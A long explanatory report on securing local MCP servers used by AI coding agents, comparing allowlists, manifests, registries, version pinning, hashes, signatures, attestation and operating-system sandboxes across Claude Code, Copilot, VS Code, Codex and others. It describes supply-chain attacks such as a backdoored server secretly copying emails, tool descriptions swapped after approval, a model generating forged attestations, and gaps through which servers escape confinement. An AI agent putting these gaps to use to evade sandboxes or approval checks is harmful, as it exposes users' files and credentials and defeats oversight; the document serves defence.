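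Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* describes a compromise between checking names and checking whole commands. Amp, also a coding agent, reads the runner's arguments to identify the package, then looks for it in a registry chosen by the organisation's administrators. The folder in Maria's entry could change without a new approval, but a different package would need one. To find the package name, Amp has to understand twelve ways of invoking runners. It blocks packages from web addresses or local folders, as well as options and variables that could make the runner execute something else, but it allows other runner options for compatibility. Its protection therefore depends, like WeKnora's, on how well its developers know each runner, although Amp starts from a list of approved packages and WeKnora had none.

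### Preconfigured servers chosen by identifier

If users do not write commands, the application has no arguments to check. Cantina recommends a catalogue in which the user selects a server's identifier and the platform looks up the command internally. A request to start Maria's server would then contain the identifier `reports` and no other launch details. The application also has to reject any request that includes a command, even if its own screens never send one, which DocsGPT did not do.

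An identifier protects only if the application supplies the command. According to Cline's *MCP Server Controls*, administrators of this coding agent list approved identifiers such as `filesystem`. The agent compares each identifier with the label in the user's own configuration file, where the user also writes the command, so any program labelled `filesystem` passes. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* acknowledges the same weakness in an older Copilot feature, which users can bypass by editing their configuration files, and directs administrators to the newer command rules. Anthropic warns that a label "is not a security control". Labels help prevent honest mistakes and keep lists readable, but they do not show which program will run.

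### Manifest-only execution

Manifest-only execution, which bdtechtalks recommends to engineering teams, resembles the catalogue, but a manifest changes only when someone deploys a new file, which a colleague can review first. A catalogue may sit in a database that an administrator edits through a web page. The launcher also accepts commands only from the manifest, whereas an application with a catalogue may still let users enter custom commands, which leaves all the problems of custom commands in place.

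Claude Code comes close with the file `managed-mcp.json`, which gives the complete launch command and environment for each server. The file sits in a system folder that only an administrator can write to. When it is present, users cannot add their own servers, though the client makes a few exceptions, such as the server built into its VS Code extension. A separate setting lets administrators provide servers without taking over the whole configuration, but it accepts only remote servers. Claude Code drops any entry there that contains a command, so an error in that setting cannot start a program on every employee's laptop.

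Several research designs put more than a command into the manifest. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example manifest for a file server, as an illustration rather than something ready to deploy. It includes an identity and version, the operations the server offers, the permissions it requests, an expiry time and the publisher's signature. In *AgentBound* (2025), the server's publisher ships a manifest of general capabilities, such as reading and writing files, which the agent narrows to particular permissions at run time. If the agent requests a permission outside those capabilities, the system aborts the run.

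A publisher's manifest cannot replace an organisation's manifest. The publisher knows what the server needs, but a malicious publisher can request everything. The application's developer or an administrator therefore has to decide what may start, and can use the publisher's manifest as a starting point.

A permission in a manifest also has no effect until something enforces it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under tight control, fixes each manifest's identity and tool schemas before the agent makes any call. But a trusted local server it starts still runs as ordinary code under the host's account.

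### Maria's file server under three rules

Suppose an administrator approves Maria's original entry, which runs `npx` with the arguments `-y`, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem` and `/Users/maria/Reports`. A name list would contain only `npx`. A whole-command list would contain the executable and all three arguments. A manifest might look like this (the version number is invented):

```json
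{
  "id": "reports",
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem@1.2.3",
           "/Users/maria/Reports"],
  "env": {}
}
```

Maria's configuration would then contain only the identifier `reports`. The table shows which later changes each rule would stop from taking effect, assuming only the administrator can edit the list or manifest.

| Later change | Name list | Whole-command list | Manifest |
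|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces `npx` with a shell | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone substitutes a different package | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Someone widens the folder to `/Users/maria` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Someone adds an environment variable that alters what `npx` runs | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The publisher releases a new version | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Someone replaces the `npx` program on the laptop's disk | Missed | Missed | Missed |

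The fifth row depends on how the administrator wrote the entry. A whole-command list would also block new releases if the approved command included a version number, and a manifest that omitted the version number would allow them. Of the 1,063 setups in *Scanning the Harness* that configured MCP, 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version.

Rules that compare text cannot detect the last change, because the text stays the same. OpenAI's developers accepted this limit in Codex. They considered recording a fingerprint of each approved program, but every legitimate update would have changed the fingerprint and blocked the server.

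The third row shows the value of strict matching and its main inconvenience. The rule prevents anyone from opening Maria's whole home folder to the server, but it also prevents Maria from adding a second folder and does not work for a colleague whose reports are in `/Users/tom/Reports`. Anthropic's sample rule for the same file server uses a single dot for the folder, which means the folder where the server starts. This works for everyone, but the permitted folder then depends on where the client runs. A manifest could instead include a placeholder for the folder. The application would have to insert the user's choice as exactly one argument and check that the resolved path is somewhere the organisation allows.

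### What the restrictions cost

Allowlists are most likely to block servers that people write themselves. After LiteLLM's upgrade, any saved server whose program is not on the list fails to start until someone edits the server's entry or adds the program to the list. Lists that match the whole command are harder on developers, because adding one debugging option to a server's command blocks it. The later section on unsafe modes discusses offering developers an override.

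How a client reports a blocked server greatly affects how annoying the block is. In Claude Code, if a new policy blocks a server, it disappears from the list without warning, and Anthropic tells administrators to inform users themselves. The first version of the Codex restriction also disabled servers without giving a reason. Its developers had considered having Codex stop with an error at startup, but then a single unapproved server would have made the whole tool unusable. Under pjdoland's proposal, a user who tries to save a forbidden entry gets an error message that explains the policy, and the extension does not write the entry to disk. If the extension finds a forbidden entry later, it logs a warning and loads the other servers. This is the most helpful of the three approaches, and users see the message while they still remember what they were trying to do.

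Somebody also has to keep the list current. Cline recommends a quarterly review for teams of 5 to 20 developers, a monthly one for organisations of up to 100, and a formal approval process for larger ones. Updates to the client can change what an existing list does. Claude Code used to apply the allowlist to every server in `managed-mcp.json`, and some administrators may have relied on this to keep a few of those servers from loading. Since version 2.1.259, most servers in the file skip that check, so servers that the list had blocked can start loading after the upgrade without any notice.

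Clients treat an empty allowlist differently, so an administrator who manages several has to learn how each one behaves. In Claude Code, VS Code and Codex, an empty allowlist blocks every server that the list governs, while in Cline and the Notebook Intelligence proposal it permits them all. Clients also differ in what they do when they cannot read or fetch their rules. GitHub's Copilot tools block servers if the policy is malformed, and if Amp cannot reach the registry, it blocks every server that it would start. Codex, however, continues without the rules it downloads from OpenAI if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. That keeps people working through an outage but makes the restriction weak, because losing the network connection can remove it.

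Commands and paths vary between operating systems, so a strict list needs more entries to cover them all. A rule that refers to `${HOME}` on a Mac needs `${USERPROFILE}` on Windows. One of OpenAI's configuration examples launches the same kind of script with `python3` on Unix systems and `py -3` on Windows. Neither LiteLLM's default list nor llmist's contains `py`, so both would block a server launched that way on Windows.

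No single list covers every client on a computer. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of the applications it examined keep their server list in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`, so a tool that audits launch commands cannot check just one standard location. The study also found that 18.9% of the applications implement the client side of the protocol themselves, so a manifest rule in the official SDKs would not apply to them. Even within VS Code, Copilot's rules do not cover every agent, because the editor can also run agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that do not enforce those rules, including the restrictions on MCP servers. VS Code disables both by default when an organisation has set such rules, but an administrator can allow them again.

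For a web application with many users, a catalogue or manifest is worth these drawbacks, because the operators already decide which servers to offer and strangers have no good reason to supply commands. A company can reasonably put whole-command rules on its employees' laptops if someone has time to maintain them. Maria, working alone on her computer, would have to approve her own list, and a strict one would mostly protect her from changes someone else makes to her configuration.

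## Checking where a server comes from and whether it has changed

Even if an administrator approves Maria's launch command word for word, `npx` may fetch harmful code. The package may have been malicious from the start, or its publisher may release a harmful version later under the same name. In 2025, the backdoored npm package `postmark-mcp` sent an outsider a hidden copy of every email it handled. In *OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, Osorio lists this case among the known risks of MCP servers and suggests asking what a package contains, who built it and how.

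When MCP was new, users had few ways to check where a server came from or whether it had changed. In April 2025, Wiz's *Research Briefing* compared installing a local server to installing any unknown program, and found that the usual installation methods involved no version pinning or signing. Several kinds of check now exist, each covering a different part of the problem.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
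|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The client requests the same release every time | Whether that release is safe, and which versions of other packages come with it |
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded | Whether the recorded file was safe |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's private key signed the file | Whether the publisher is honest, and whether someone stole the key |
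| Registry review | The server met the operator's rules when the operator looked at it | Anything the rules do not cover, and any later version that nobody reviews |
| Organisation-only registry | Someone in the organisation chose to list the server | Whether the listed program is the one that runs, if the client compares only names |

### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

Adding a version number to the package name in Maria's entry stops `npx` from moving to a newer release. This works fairly well with npm, which does not let publishers replace a released version. It works less well with container images, because a publisher can move a label such as `latest` to a different image.

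A pin also covers only the package it names. Most packages accept a range of versions for their dependencies, so two installations of the same pinned server can contain different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every dependency, but a bare `npx` command normally runs without one. An organisation can instead install the server in advance from a lockfile and have the launch command start the installed copy.

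A cryptographic hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches a given hash. The client has to compare the package's hash with the recorded one before installing it, because some packages run scripts during installation. A match shows only that the file has not changed since its hash was recorded, so a package that was already malicious when the administrator recorded its hash will still pass.

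A publisher can sign each release with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. New releases from the same publisher then pass without anyone recording a new hash, but a dishonest publisher, or someone who has stolen the key, can also issue a harmful update that passes. The client also needs a reliable way to find out which key belongs to which publisher, because an attacker can sign with their own key.

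### Registry review and the marketplace test

Registries could spare users some of this work by examining servers before listing them, but the official MCP Registry mainly checks ownership. For container images, it looks for a label inside the image that matches the server's listed name, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package*. This makes it harder to list someone else's image as one's own, but it does not show what the code does. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw, fixed in version 1.7.9, that let some publishers avoid the ownership check.

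To test how carefully other operators review submissions, OX Security submitted a harmless server, standing in for a malicious one, to 11 MCP marketplaces. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine accepted it without any review and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, keeping it out of the catalogue. The summary does not account for the eleventh marketplace or describe GitHub's review.

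The test is good evidence that a listing in a typical marketplace is almost no indication that a server is safe. It is weaker evidence that GitHub's registry review works, because the review blocked one trial server but might miss a better disguised one. The reported result also covers only new listings, not updates to servers already accepted. OX Security's advice to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry is a sensible first filter, but users still need to pin what they install.

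### GitHub's "Registry only" policy

A company can also run its own registry and restrict employees to it. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) announced this feature in September for the preview edition of Microsoft's VS Code editor. Under the default policy, "Allow all", the company's registry is only a list of recommendations. Under "Registry only", the editor blocks every server that is not in the registry and shows a message about the policy.

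For local servers, however, the editor compared only the server's identifier. GitHub called this a known limitation and promised that October's release would also check command paths, arguments and environment variables. When the policy reached the stable edition, the editor still checked local servers only by name, according to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*. It checked remote servers by name and web address, so GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers.

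GitHub's "Registry only" feature is still in public preview, and GitHub no longer recommends it for restricting access because users can bypass its name check by editing their configuration files. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes the feature as "not prioritized for development".

GitHub instead added the stricter matching to the managed settings file, whose command rules are described in the previous section. A server must pass every layer of policy that applies. GitHub enforces these rules in VS Code, the Copilot app and the Copilot command-line tool, and plans to add other clients. Until then, companies whose developers use editors such as Xcode may have only the weaker policy.

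### Identity checks in the Windows registry

Microsoft is building Windows features that check a server's publisher and tools. Its on-device agent registry, which Microsoft still labels as prerelease, lists the MCP servers registered on one computer. Agents use it to find and connect to servers.

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced five requirements for entry, all subject to change. Publishers would have to sign their code, give the server a package identity, declare the privileges it needs, keep its tool definitions fixed while it runs, and have its interfaces tested for security. The registration instructions now cover the first four requirements but don't describe a security test.

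A package identity is a name that Windows can recognise and connect to a publisher. A server gets one if its developer distributes it in MSIX, a Windows application format, or adds an MSIX package to an existing program. For a production release, the developer needs a certificate that belongs to the Microsoft Trusted Root Program, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*. Windows then registers the server automatically when a user installs the application. The certificate identifies the publisher but does not mean anyone has examined the server's code. It also allows trust to be withdrawn later, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) includes revocable signatures among its principles for agents.

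The registry requires the publisher to list every tool in the manifest, with its description and schemas. This list and the server's name and version must exactly match what the server returns at run time. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* warns that a server whose answers differ from its manifest will no longer run in the default mode. The fixed list also lets a client find out which tools a server offers without starting it.

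This comparison covers what a server reports about its tools, not how they work. A publisher could release a new signed version in which a tool keeps its name and description but now copies files to another computer, and the tool list would still match.

Windows also identifies the client. *ODR* (2026) describes how the preview software does this, based on reverse engineering by the security company Origin. Windows replaces the server's launch command with one that starts its own program, `odr.exe`, which passes messages between client and server. Before connecting them, `odr.exe` collects the client's certificate details and package identity, and checks whether policy permits the connection. Origin did not report any attempt to get around these checks.

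### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Windows can check only servers on Windows machines. A proposal from May 2026 would let any client verify a server through a signed document that the server publishes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that Metere's company, Enclawed, built so that its agent could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers.

The document identifies the server, its publisher and version, and the key used to sign the document. It also states the server's clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. It contains no hash of the server's code and no list of its tools, so it does not attest to what the server does.

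Before making any tool call, the client goes through these checks in order and refuses the server at the first failure:

1. The document is readable and states that it is for an MCP server.
2. It includes a signature and the identifier of the signing key.
3. The key is in the client's trust root, a list of accepted keys that the client locks when it starts.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root lets this key vouch for the clearance that the document claims.
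6. The signature matches the document's contents.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the client requires.
8. If the document names particular web hosts, the server is on one of them.

Even when a server passes the checks, the model can use only the tools that the operator has permitted for that server. The client refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. Enclawed's strict edition blocks servers that fail a check, while its open edition warns the application and lets it decide. Both editions keep a log in which later changes can be detected.

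Metere reports that the software passed all 48 of its tests. He then had a language model, Llama 3.2, try to get past the checks. It produced 27,025 different names for tools that were not on the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused every one. These totals are less impressive than they look because the client accepts only exact tool names and the model had no signing key, so a correct implementation would refuse them all. Metere notes that the result does not depend on how capable the model is. The testing was more useful for revealing that an earlier version did not properly tie a document to its host, which led to the eighth check.

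The company also tried the system on Google's live Gmail server. Google does not publish an attestation, so Enclawed used a manifest it had signed itself. The trial showed that the list of permitted tools worked with a real service, but it did not test an attestation from an outside publisher.

A more basic problem is that the client looks for the document at a fixed address on the server's website, and a local stdio server has no website. Metere also lets a server include the document in its reply to `initialize`, but by then the program is running, and the July revision of MCP removed that message. The design can help a client decide whether to send data to a remote service, but not whether to start a program on Maria's laptop.

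The matching proposal to change MCP itself, SEP-2809, was listed as a draft in Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, which the project's security interest group adopted in June 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal can go further only if a working group sponsors it and brings it to the Core Maintainers for review. The charter also listed two related open questions, with nobody leading either: how to protect the supply chain of server packages, and what should happen when a server's tools change after approval.

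### Why approval must attach to content

Metere's system leaves detecting later changes to separate monitoring software, because it checks only the server's identity when the client connects. The NSA's analysts complained that approved servers often change without notice to users. They point out that small improvements in the background can add up until a once harmless service reaches sensitive resources without any review. They also describe a WhatsApp demonstration in which the malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

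An approval that refers only to a server's name still applies after all such changes. Cursor fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-54136, in which a server the user had approved stayed approved after someone changed its configuration.

The client should therefore record what the user or administrator approved, and treat the approval as void if any of it changes. For Maria's server, the record might look like this, with invented values:

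```json
{
  "id": "reports",
  "package": "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem@1.2.3",
  "args": ["/Users/maria/Reports"],
  "env": {},
  "package_sha256": "9c41…e07b",
  "tools_sha256": "52fa…18d3"
}
```

The first hash covers the package, and the client can check it before starting the program. To cover the dependencies too, the administrator would hash the lockfile or a bundle that contains them all. The second hash, which Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* calls a tool fingerprint, covers the tools' descriptions and schemas. With an ordinary stdio server, the client can check the fingerprint only after the program has started, but still before the model reads the descriptions. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, a proposal for an internet standard, has authors sign their tool definitions so that a client can also tell whether a changed definition came from the original author.

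To check a local server for changes, a client needs both the package hash and the fingerprint of the server's descriptions. Only the package hash changes if a publisher edits the code without editing the descriptions, while a server that downloads new descriptions after it starts changes only the fingerprint. Neither hash covers other code that the server downloads while running, so a client that depends on these checks should also restrict the server's network access. The client never sees a remote server's code, so it can check only the fingerprint.

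### What the checks cost

Pinning delays security fixes as well as harmful updates. A developer who had pinned MCP Inspector to a version before 0.14.1 would have kept its code-execution flaw until someone changed the pin. Organisations that pin versions therefore need to follow vulnerability announcements and know where they use each version. The NSA's analysts recommend an inventory of all MCP tools with their versions, patch history and known security problems. They also note that the developers of many popular servers have stopped maintaining them, so some pinned servers may never be fixed.

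Tying approval to content also means more approval requests. If a publisher corrects a spelling mistake in a tool description, the fingerprint changes and the client has to ask again. Users who see many such requests may start to accept them without reading. A client can limit this problem by showing only the differences, or by letting an administrator approve a release once for everybody. Some products are designed for convenience instead. For example, Amp's registry approval covers a package's name but not its version, so employees receive fixes immediately but would receive a harmful release just as quickly.

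Signing and identity rules favour large publishers. Microsoft says a server must be an executable file with a package identity to run in the default Windows environment. Maria's file server is a JavaScript package that `npx` fetches, so somebody would have to repackage it first. A company that already sells Windows software probably has a certificate and staff who know the format, but a volunteer who maintains a small server may have neither. According to Microsoft's *MCP server overview*, developers can install servers without an identity as MCP bundles, but agents cannot reach these through the registry unless the user turns on a setting that reduces protection. Metere's scheme could also exclude small publishers, since a legitimate server fails if its signer's key is not one that the client accepts.

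Except for pinning and locally recorded hashes, these arrangements also make users depend on whoever runs the registry or controls the list of trusted keys. That operator can remove a useful server, approve a bad one or make a mistake in its own software. A company that runs its own registry avoids some of this dependence but has to maintain it. GitHub requires such a registry to follow the MCP specification and answer requests over HTTPS, whereas GitHub's managed settings file needs no separate server. With Amp, a registry on a private network works for local servers on that network, but Amp blocks remote servers until its own service can also reach the registry.

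## Confining the program once it runs

Pinned versions and hashes determine which code starts on Maria's laptop, but that code may still contain a mistake or come from a dishonest publisher. Only the file server's own code keeps it inside `/Users/maria/Reports`, so it could also open her tax records. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces this limit, whatever the program tries to do.

### What the operating system can limit

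A program opens files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally checks only whether the user's account has access. To confine a server, the client runs a small wrapper program that adds further rules and then starts the server, which cannot remove them. If the rules permit writing only in the reports folder, the kernel blocks every other write, even where Maria's own account has permission.

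Each operating system has its own mechanisms for confining a running program. macOS has Seatbelt. On Linux, many products use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system, with some folders missing or read-only. Linux also has Landlock, which restricts access to particular paths, and seccomp, which limits the kinds of request a process may make to the kernel. Holmwood (2026) reports in *MXC Internals* that OpenAI's Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs and combines Landlock with seccomp on Linux.

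People want to permit network access by name, such as `api.example.com`, but the kernel works with numerical addresses. The sandbox therefore blocks all network access except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy compares each requested hostname with lists of allowed and denied domains. It also normally refuses an allowed name that leads only to a local address, so that nobody can use a harmless-looking name to reach a service on the user's own machine.

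A process that can read a password and contact one outside domain can send the password there, so credentials need their own rules. The sandbox can block the file that holds a secret, or remove an environment variable before the process starts. It can also mask the secret by giving the process a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls masking "a grant of use, not a redaction". It keeps a server from copying an access key but still lets the server act with it.

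Any program the server starts inherits the same limits, so the server cannot escape them by starting another program. It might still get around them through a program already running outside the sandbox, so a sandbox must also restrict communication between programs. Anthropic warns that access to the socket that controls Docker, the container software, effectively gives a process access to the whole host system. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another.

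### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own set of files and a separate view of the computer's processes and network. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. Both can run an MCP server and isolate it more strongly than an operating-system sandbox does, but with more overhead.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
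|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the program from the computer | Extra rules on an ordinary process | A separate view of the system, on a shared kernel | A kernel of its own, on simulated hardware |
| What a kernel flaw could expose | The user's computer | The computer or virtual machine that hosts the container | At first only the virtual machine |
| User files visible at the start | Often all of them, for reading | None until someone shares a folder | None until someone shares a folder |
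| Start-up cost | Close to that of an ordinary program | Small once the image is on the machine | A whole operating system has to start and needs memory of its own |
| Platform support | A different mechanism on each system | Linux containers need a virtual machine on macOS and Windows | All major desktop systems, on suitable hardware |

Whichever technology in the table someone chooses, they can configure it in a way that removes most of its protection. A container that shares Maria's entire home folder protects her files no better than an ordinary process does. Containers also usually have open network access by default, so a server in a container with one shared folder can still send that folder's contents anywhere.

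Vendors differ in where they confine the agent. According to Holmwood, Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, and adds seccomp and a list of permitted network destinations. Hosted products from Google and LangChain run the work in a virtual machine or container on someone else's hardware. GitHub similarly runs temporary Linux environments for Copilot. During the preview, it charged $0.000024 per second of computing and $0.000003 per second for each gibibyte of memory, or about nine cents an hour plus one cent per gibibyte. That is cheap, but Maria would have to upload her reports before a hosted environment could work on them.

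An operating-system sandbox is a reasonable choice for a file server that someone uses every day, because it starts quickly and works directly on the user's folder. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that the editor's agent sandboxing is not a virtual machine or a user-account boundary, so a server from an unknown source should run under stronger isolation. If a client starts a containerised server over stdio, the container has to run in the foreground.

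### Coverage comes first

Even a product with a good sandbox may run MCP servers outside it, where its rules don't apply. Claude Code is the clearest example. Its sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs and the processes they start. Local MCP servers run outside it "with your full access", in Anthropic's words, as do hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Soldani's handbook gives the same account in its November 2026 edition, which he checked against Anthropic's documentation of 12 November.

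Claude Code's sandbox would not restrain Maria's file server if the server misbehaved, though a user who turns on the sandbox and sees a confirmation might well assume it would. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox and follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop the agent's Read tool from opening it.

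Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime (the open-source package behind its shell sandbox). The servers that Claude Code starts run inside the same boundary. This is simple, but every server and command shares one set of permissions. If one server needs access to a customer database, every other server and command gets it too.

The other remedy is to wrap each server separately. gradion-ai, whose software runs code for agents, says that its code sandbox does not affect MCP servers either, and suggests wrapping the server's launch command. In its example for a web-fetching server, the configuration entry runs `srt`, the command for Anthropic's runtime, and passes it the name of a file of sandbox rules, followed by the server's original command. Only the configuration entry has to change, so this works with any client that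 lets users write their own launch commands.

Wrapping complicates the allowlists described earlier. A list that checks only the executable would have to allow `srt` for every server, and `srt` can start any program. A rule that matches the whole command still works, provided that only an administrator can edit the sandbox rules file.

The June 2026 preview of local sandboxing in GitHub Copilot focused on shell commands, and GitHub presented it as a foundation for broader isolation. When local sandboxing became generally available on 7 October, GitHub (2026) extended coverage to local MCP servers "where supported". For the Copilot command-line tool, GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lists a separate switch, "Sandbox MCP servers". This switch is on by default but takes effect only once the user or an administrator has turned on sandboxing itself.

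Some designs confine the agent but not necessarily the servers it uses. In Docker's *MCP gateway*, the agent runs inside a sandbox and has a single connection point, while a tool on the host manages the registered servers and their login credentials, which keeps the credentials away from the agent. Anyone assessing such a design has to check separately where each server's process runs and what it can access there.

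The defaults differ as much as the coverage. The table compares what a sandboxed process can do before anyone adds rules, except in the last column, where the server's entry has to supply the rules.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Copilot's command-line sandbox | VS Code's per-server sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Inside by default, where supported | Inside if the entry turns it on |
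| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | The project, plus selected system and developer-tool folders | Everything that no rule denies |
| Writing files | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder, temporary folders, Git data and some caches | Folders that the entry lists |
| Internet access | None until someone approves a domain | Open | Domains that the entry lists |
| Windows | Only through WSL2, a Linux environment | Recently updated Windows 11 | No |

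Claude Code lets commands read widely but gives them no network access at first, while Copilot limits reading but leaves the internet open. Either approach is defensible alone, because a process can leak data only if it can both read it and send it out. Loosening the limits on read or network access without checking the other is dangerous. Anthropic advises users who widen a rule to check that they have not undone a restriction elsewhere.

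### VS Code's sandbox for individual servers

*Visual Studio Code 1.112* (2026), released on 18 March, added a sandbox for local MCP servers that use stdio on macOS and Linux. The sandbox was not available on Windows at launch and still isn't, according to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*.

Suppose Maria adds a server that downloads exchange rates and saves them as a spreadsheet in her reports folder. It only needs to write to that folder and contact one domain. The entry below uses the current format, but the server and address are invented.

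```json
{
  "servers": {
    "rates": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/mcp/rates-server/index.js"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": { "allowWrite": ["/Users/maria/Reports"] },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.example.com"] }
      }
    }
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["/Users/maria/.ssh"] }
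  }
}
```

The setting `sandboxEnabled` turns the sandbox on for this server. The inner `sandbox` object grants permissions to it alone. The outer one holds restrictions that apply to every sandboxed server in the file, and here it blocks the folder where Maria keeps her SSH keys, which log her in to other computers. The documented rules lead to these results:

| What the server tries to do | Result |
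|---|---|
| Download rates from `api.example.com` | Succeeds |
| Save a spreadsheet in the reports folder | Succeeds |
| Overwrite every report in that folder | Succeeds |
| Write to `/Users/maria/Documents` | Fails |
| Start a helper program that writes there | Fails |
| Contact any other domain | Fails |
| Read Maria's SSH keys | Fails |
| Read a tax return in `/Users/maria/Documents` | Succeeds |
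| Send the tax return to `api.example.com` | Succeeds |

The last two rows may surprise people because the settings include `allowWrite`, `denyWrite` and `denyRead`, but no `allowRead`. A server can therefore read whatever the user can read, unless a rule forbids it. An earlier version of the VS Code documentation described a stricter sandbox, in which servers could access only the paths and domains that the user had explicitly permitted. Maria can come closer to that by denying read access to each of her other private folders, but a denylist protects only the folders she remembers to include.

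#### Requests for more access

A server may need a folder or domain that its entry does not list. In the March release, VS Code asked the user whether to grant access and then wrote the new permission into the configuration file. All the servers in that file shared one set of sandbox rules, so if Maria approved a domain for the rates server, every other sandboxed server in the file could reach it too.

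The current format fixes this by accepting permissions only inside a server's own entry. VS Code now ignores `allowWrite` and `allowedDomains` in the shared object, where the earlier documentation placed them. A configuration from the spring may therefore leave a server without access to a folder or domain it needs. This is safer than granting too much access, but someone has to move the rules by hand. The current reference describes the new settings but doesn't mention the permission prompt, so designers who want to copy the prompt should test how it behaves in the version they use.

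A prompt of this kind is convenient because nobody has to know in advance what access a server needs. But it appears at a bad moment, when the user wants the task to finish. If Maria sees a prompt to let the rates server write to her Documents folder, she needs to know why the server requires that access, and she can't tell from its failure alone.

#### Automatic approval

VS Code automatically approves all tool calls for a sandboxed server because, according to the reference, the server "runs in a controlled environment". VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* gives the example of Playwright, a server that operates a web browser. In the sandbox, Playwright can work through a task without asking for approval at every step.

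The argument is sound for damage that the sandbox prevents, but much weaker for damage inside the permitted area. The rates server can overwrite every report without a prompt, because Maria gave it write access to the folder. A browser confined to one shopping site can still place an order there, because the sandbox does not distinguish between a request that reads a price and one that spends money.

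For these servers, sandboxing replaces approval checks, although VS Code's trust guidance describes it as complementing them "rather than replacing them". A better design would skip approval for calls that only read or create files in the permitted folder and require it for deletions, purchases, messages and other actions that the user cannot easily reverse. The client would have to classify the tools itself, because a server's annotations about its own behaviour are untrusted.

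#### Where the setting applies

VS Code's own configuration format supports the setting, but the portable `.mcp.json` file, which other Copilot tools also read, does not. The feature requires a session that uses the editor's "Local" harness, the component that runs the model and its tools. Microsoft plans to remove that harness in February 2027 and advises users to move their work to the Copilot harness before then.

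Teams that write per-server rules today should plan for the change. The Copilot sandbox can include MCP servers, but the file and network settings GitHub documents apply to the whole sandbox. Maria's rates server and file server would then share their permissions unless she sandboxed them separately. VS Code's documentation also warns against assuming that a setting for one harness protects another.

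### Working out what each server needs

To sandbox a server tightly, someone has to know which folders and domains it needs. Publishers seldom state this precisely, and few users can work it out from the code. AgentBound, the 2025 research system described earlier, tries to generate an access policy from the server's source code, using an approach modeled on Android's permissions. A separate engine then enforces the policy without any change to the server.

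The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated policies for them with 80.9% accuracy. They also ran several malicious servers under the system, which blocked most of the threats, and measured negligible overhead from enforcement. The main difficulty with such a system is therefore getting the policies right.

An accuracy of about 81% is good enough for a first draft but too low for automatic deployment. If a policy leaves out a necessary permission, the server fails when somebody first uses a feature that needs it, perhaps months later. An unnecessary permission is harder to notice because the server still works. Deriving a policy from source code also cannot establish whether the server's behaviour is desirable. If a malicious file server contains code that uploads documents, an accurate policy would allow the upload. A reviewer has to compare the draft with the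 server's purpose and question, for example, why a program for sorting files needs internet access.

Some products now set permissions separately for each command. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The agent submits each shell command with a list of the hosts it needs, and the second model evaluates the command and hosts together. If it approves, the proxy allows connections to those hosts for that command only, until it ends. An administrator's fixed list overrides these permissions, and denied domains stay blocked.

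This keeps permissions from accumulating, which is the main weakness of prompts that save every answer. It would be harder to apply to an MCP server, because the server keeps running and handles many different calls. If the client allows access to a host for one call, anything else the process does at that moment can reach that host too. The reviewing model can also make mistakes.

Copilot's command-line tool automatically grants common developer programs access to the configuration and caches they need. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, the command `/sandbox policy npm install` lists the paths and network settings that an installation would receive, without running it. A client could offer the same preview for an MCP server, so that Maria would see the folders and domains before the first launch.

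The automatic grant for developer programs is convenient, but it includes read access to the package registries' settings and the tokens stored in them. Outbound connections are also open by default, so a server could read those tokens and send them elsewhere. For a server that doesn't need to install packages, a careful user would turn off either the read access or the outbound connections.

### Files that outlast the sandbox

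A sandbox confines a process, but the files the process writes stay on the disk. The sandbox escapes reported in July 2026 involved trusted programs outside the sandbox that acted on files written inside it. In such cases, harm can occur even if the sandbox confines the process perfectly, because a program with full access later treats the file as trustworthy.

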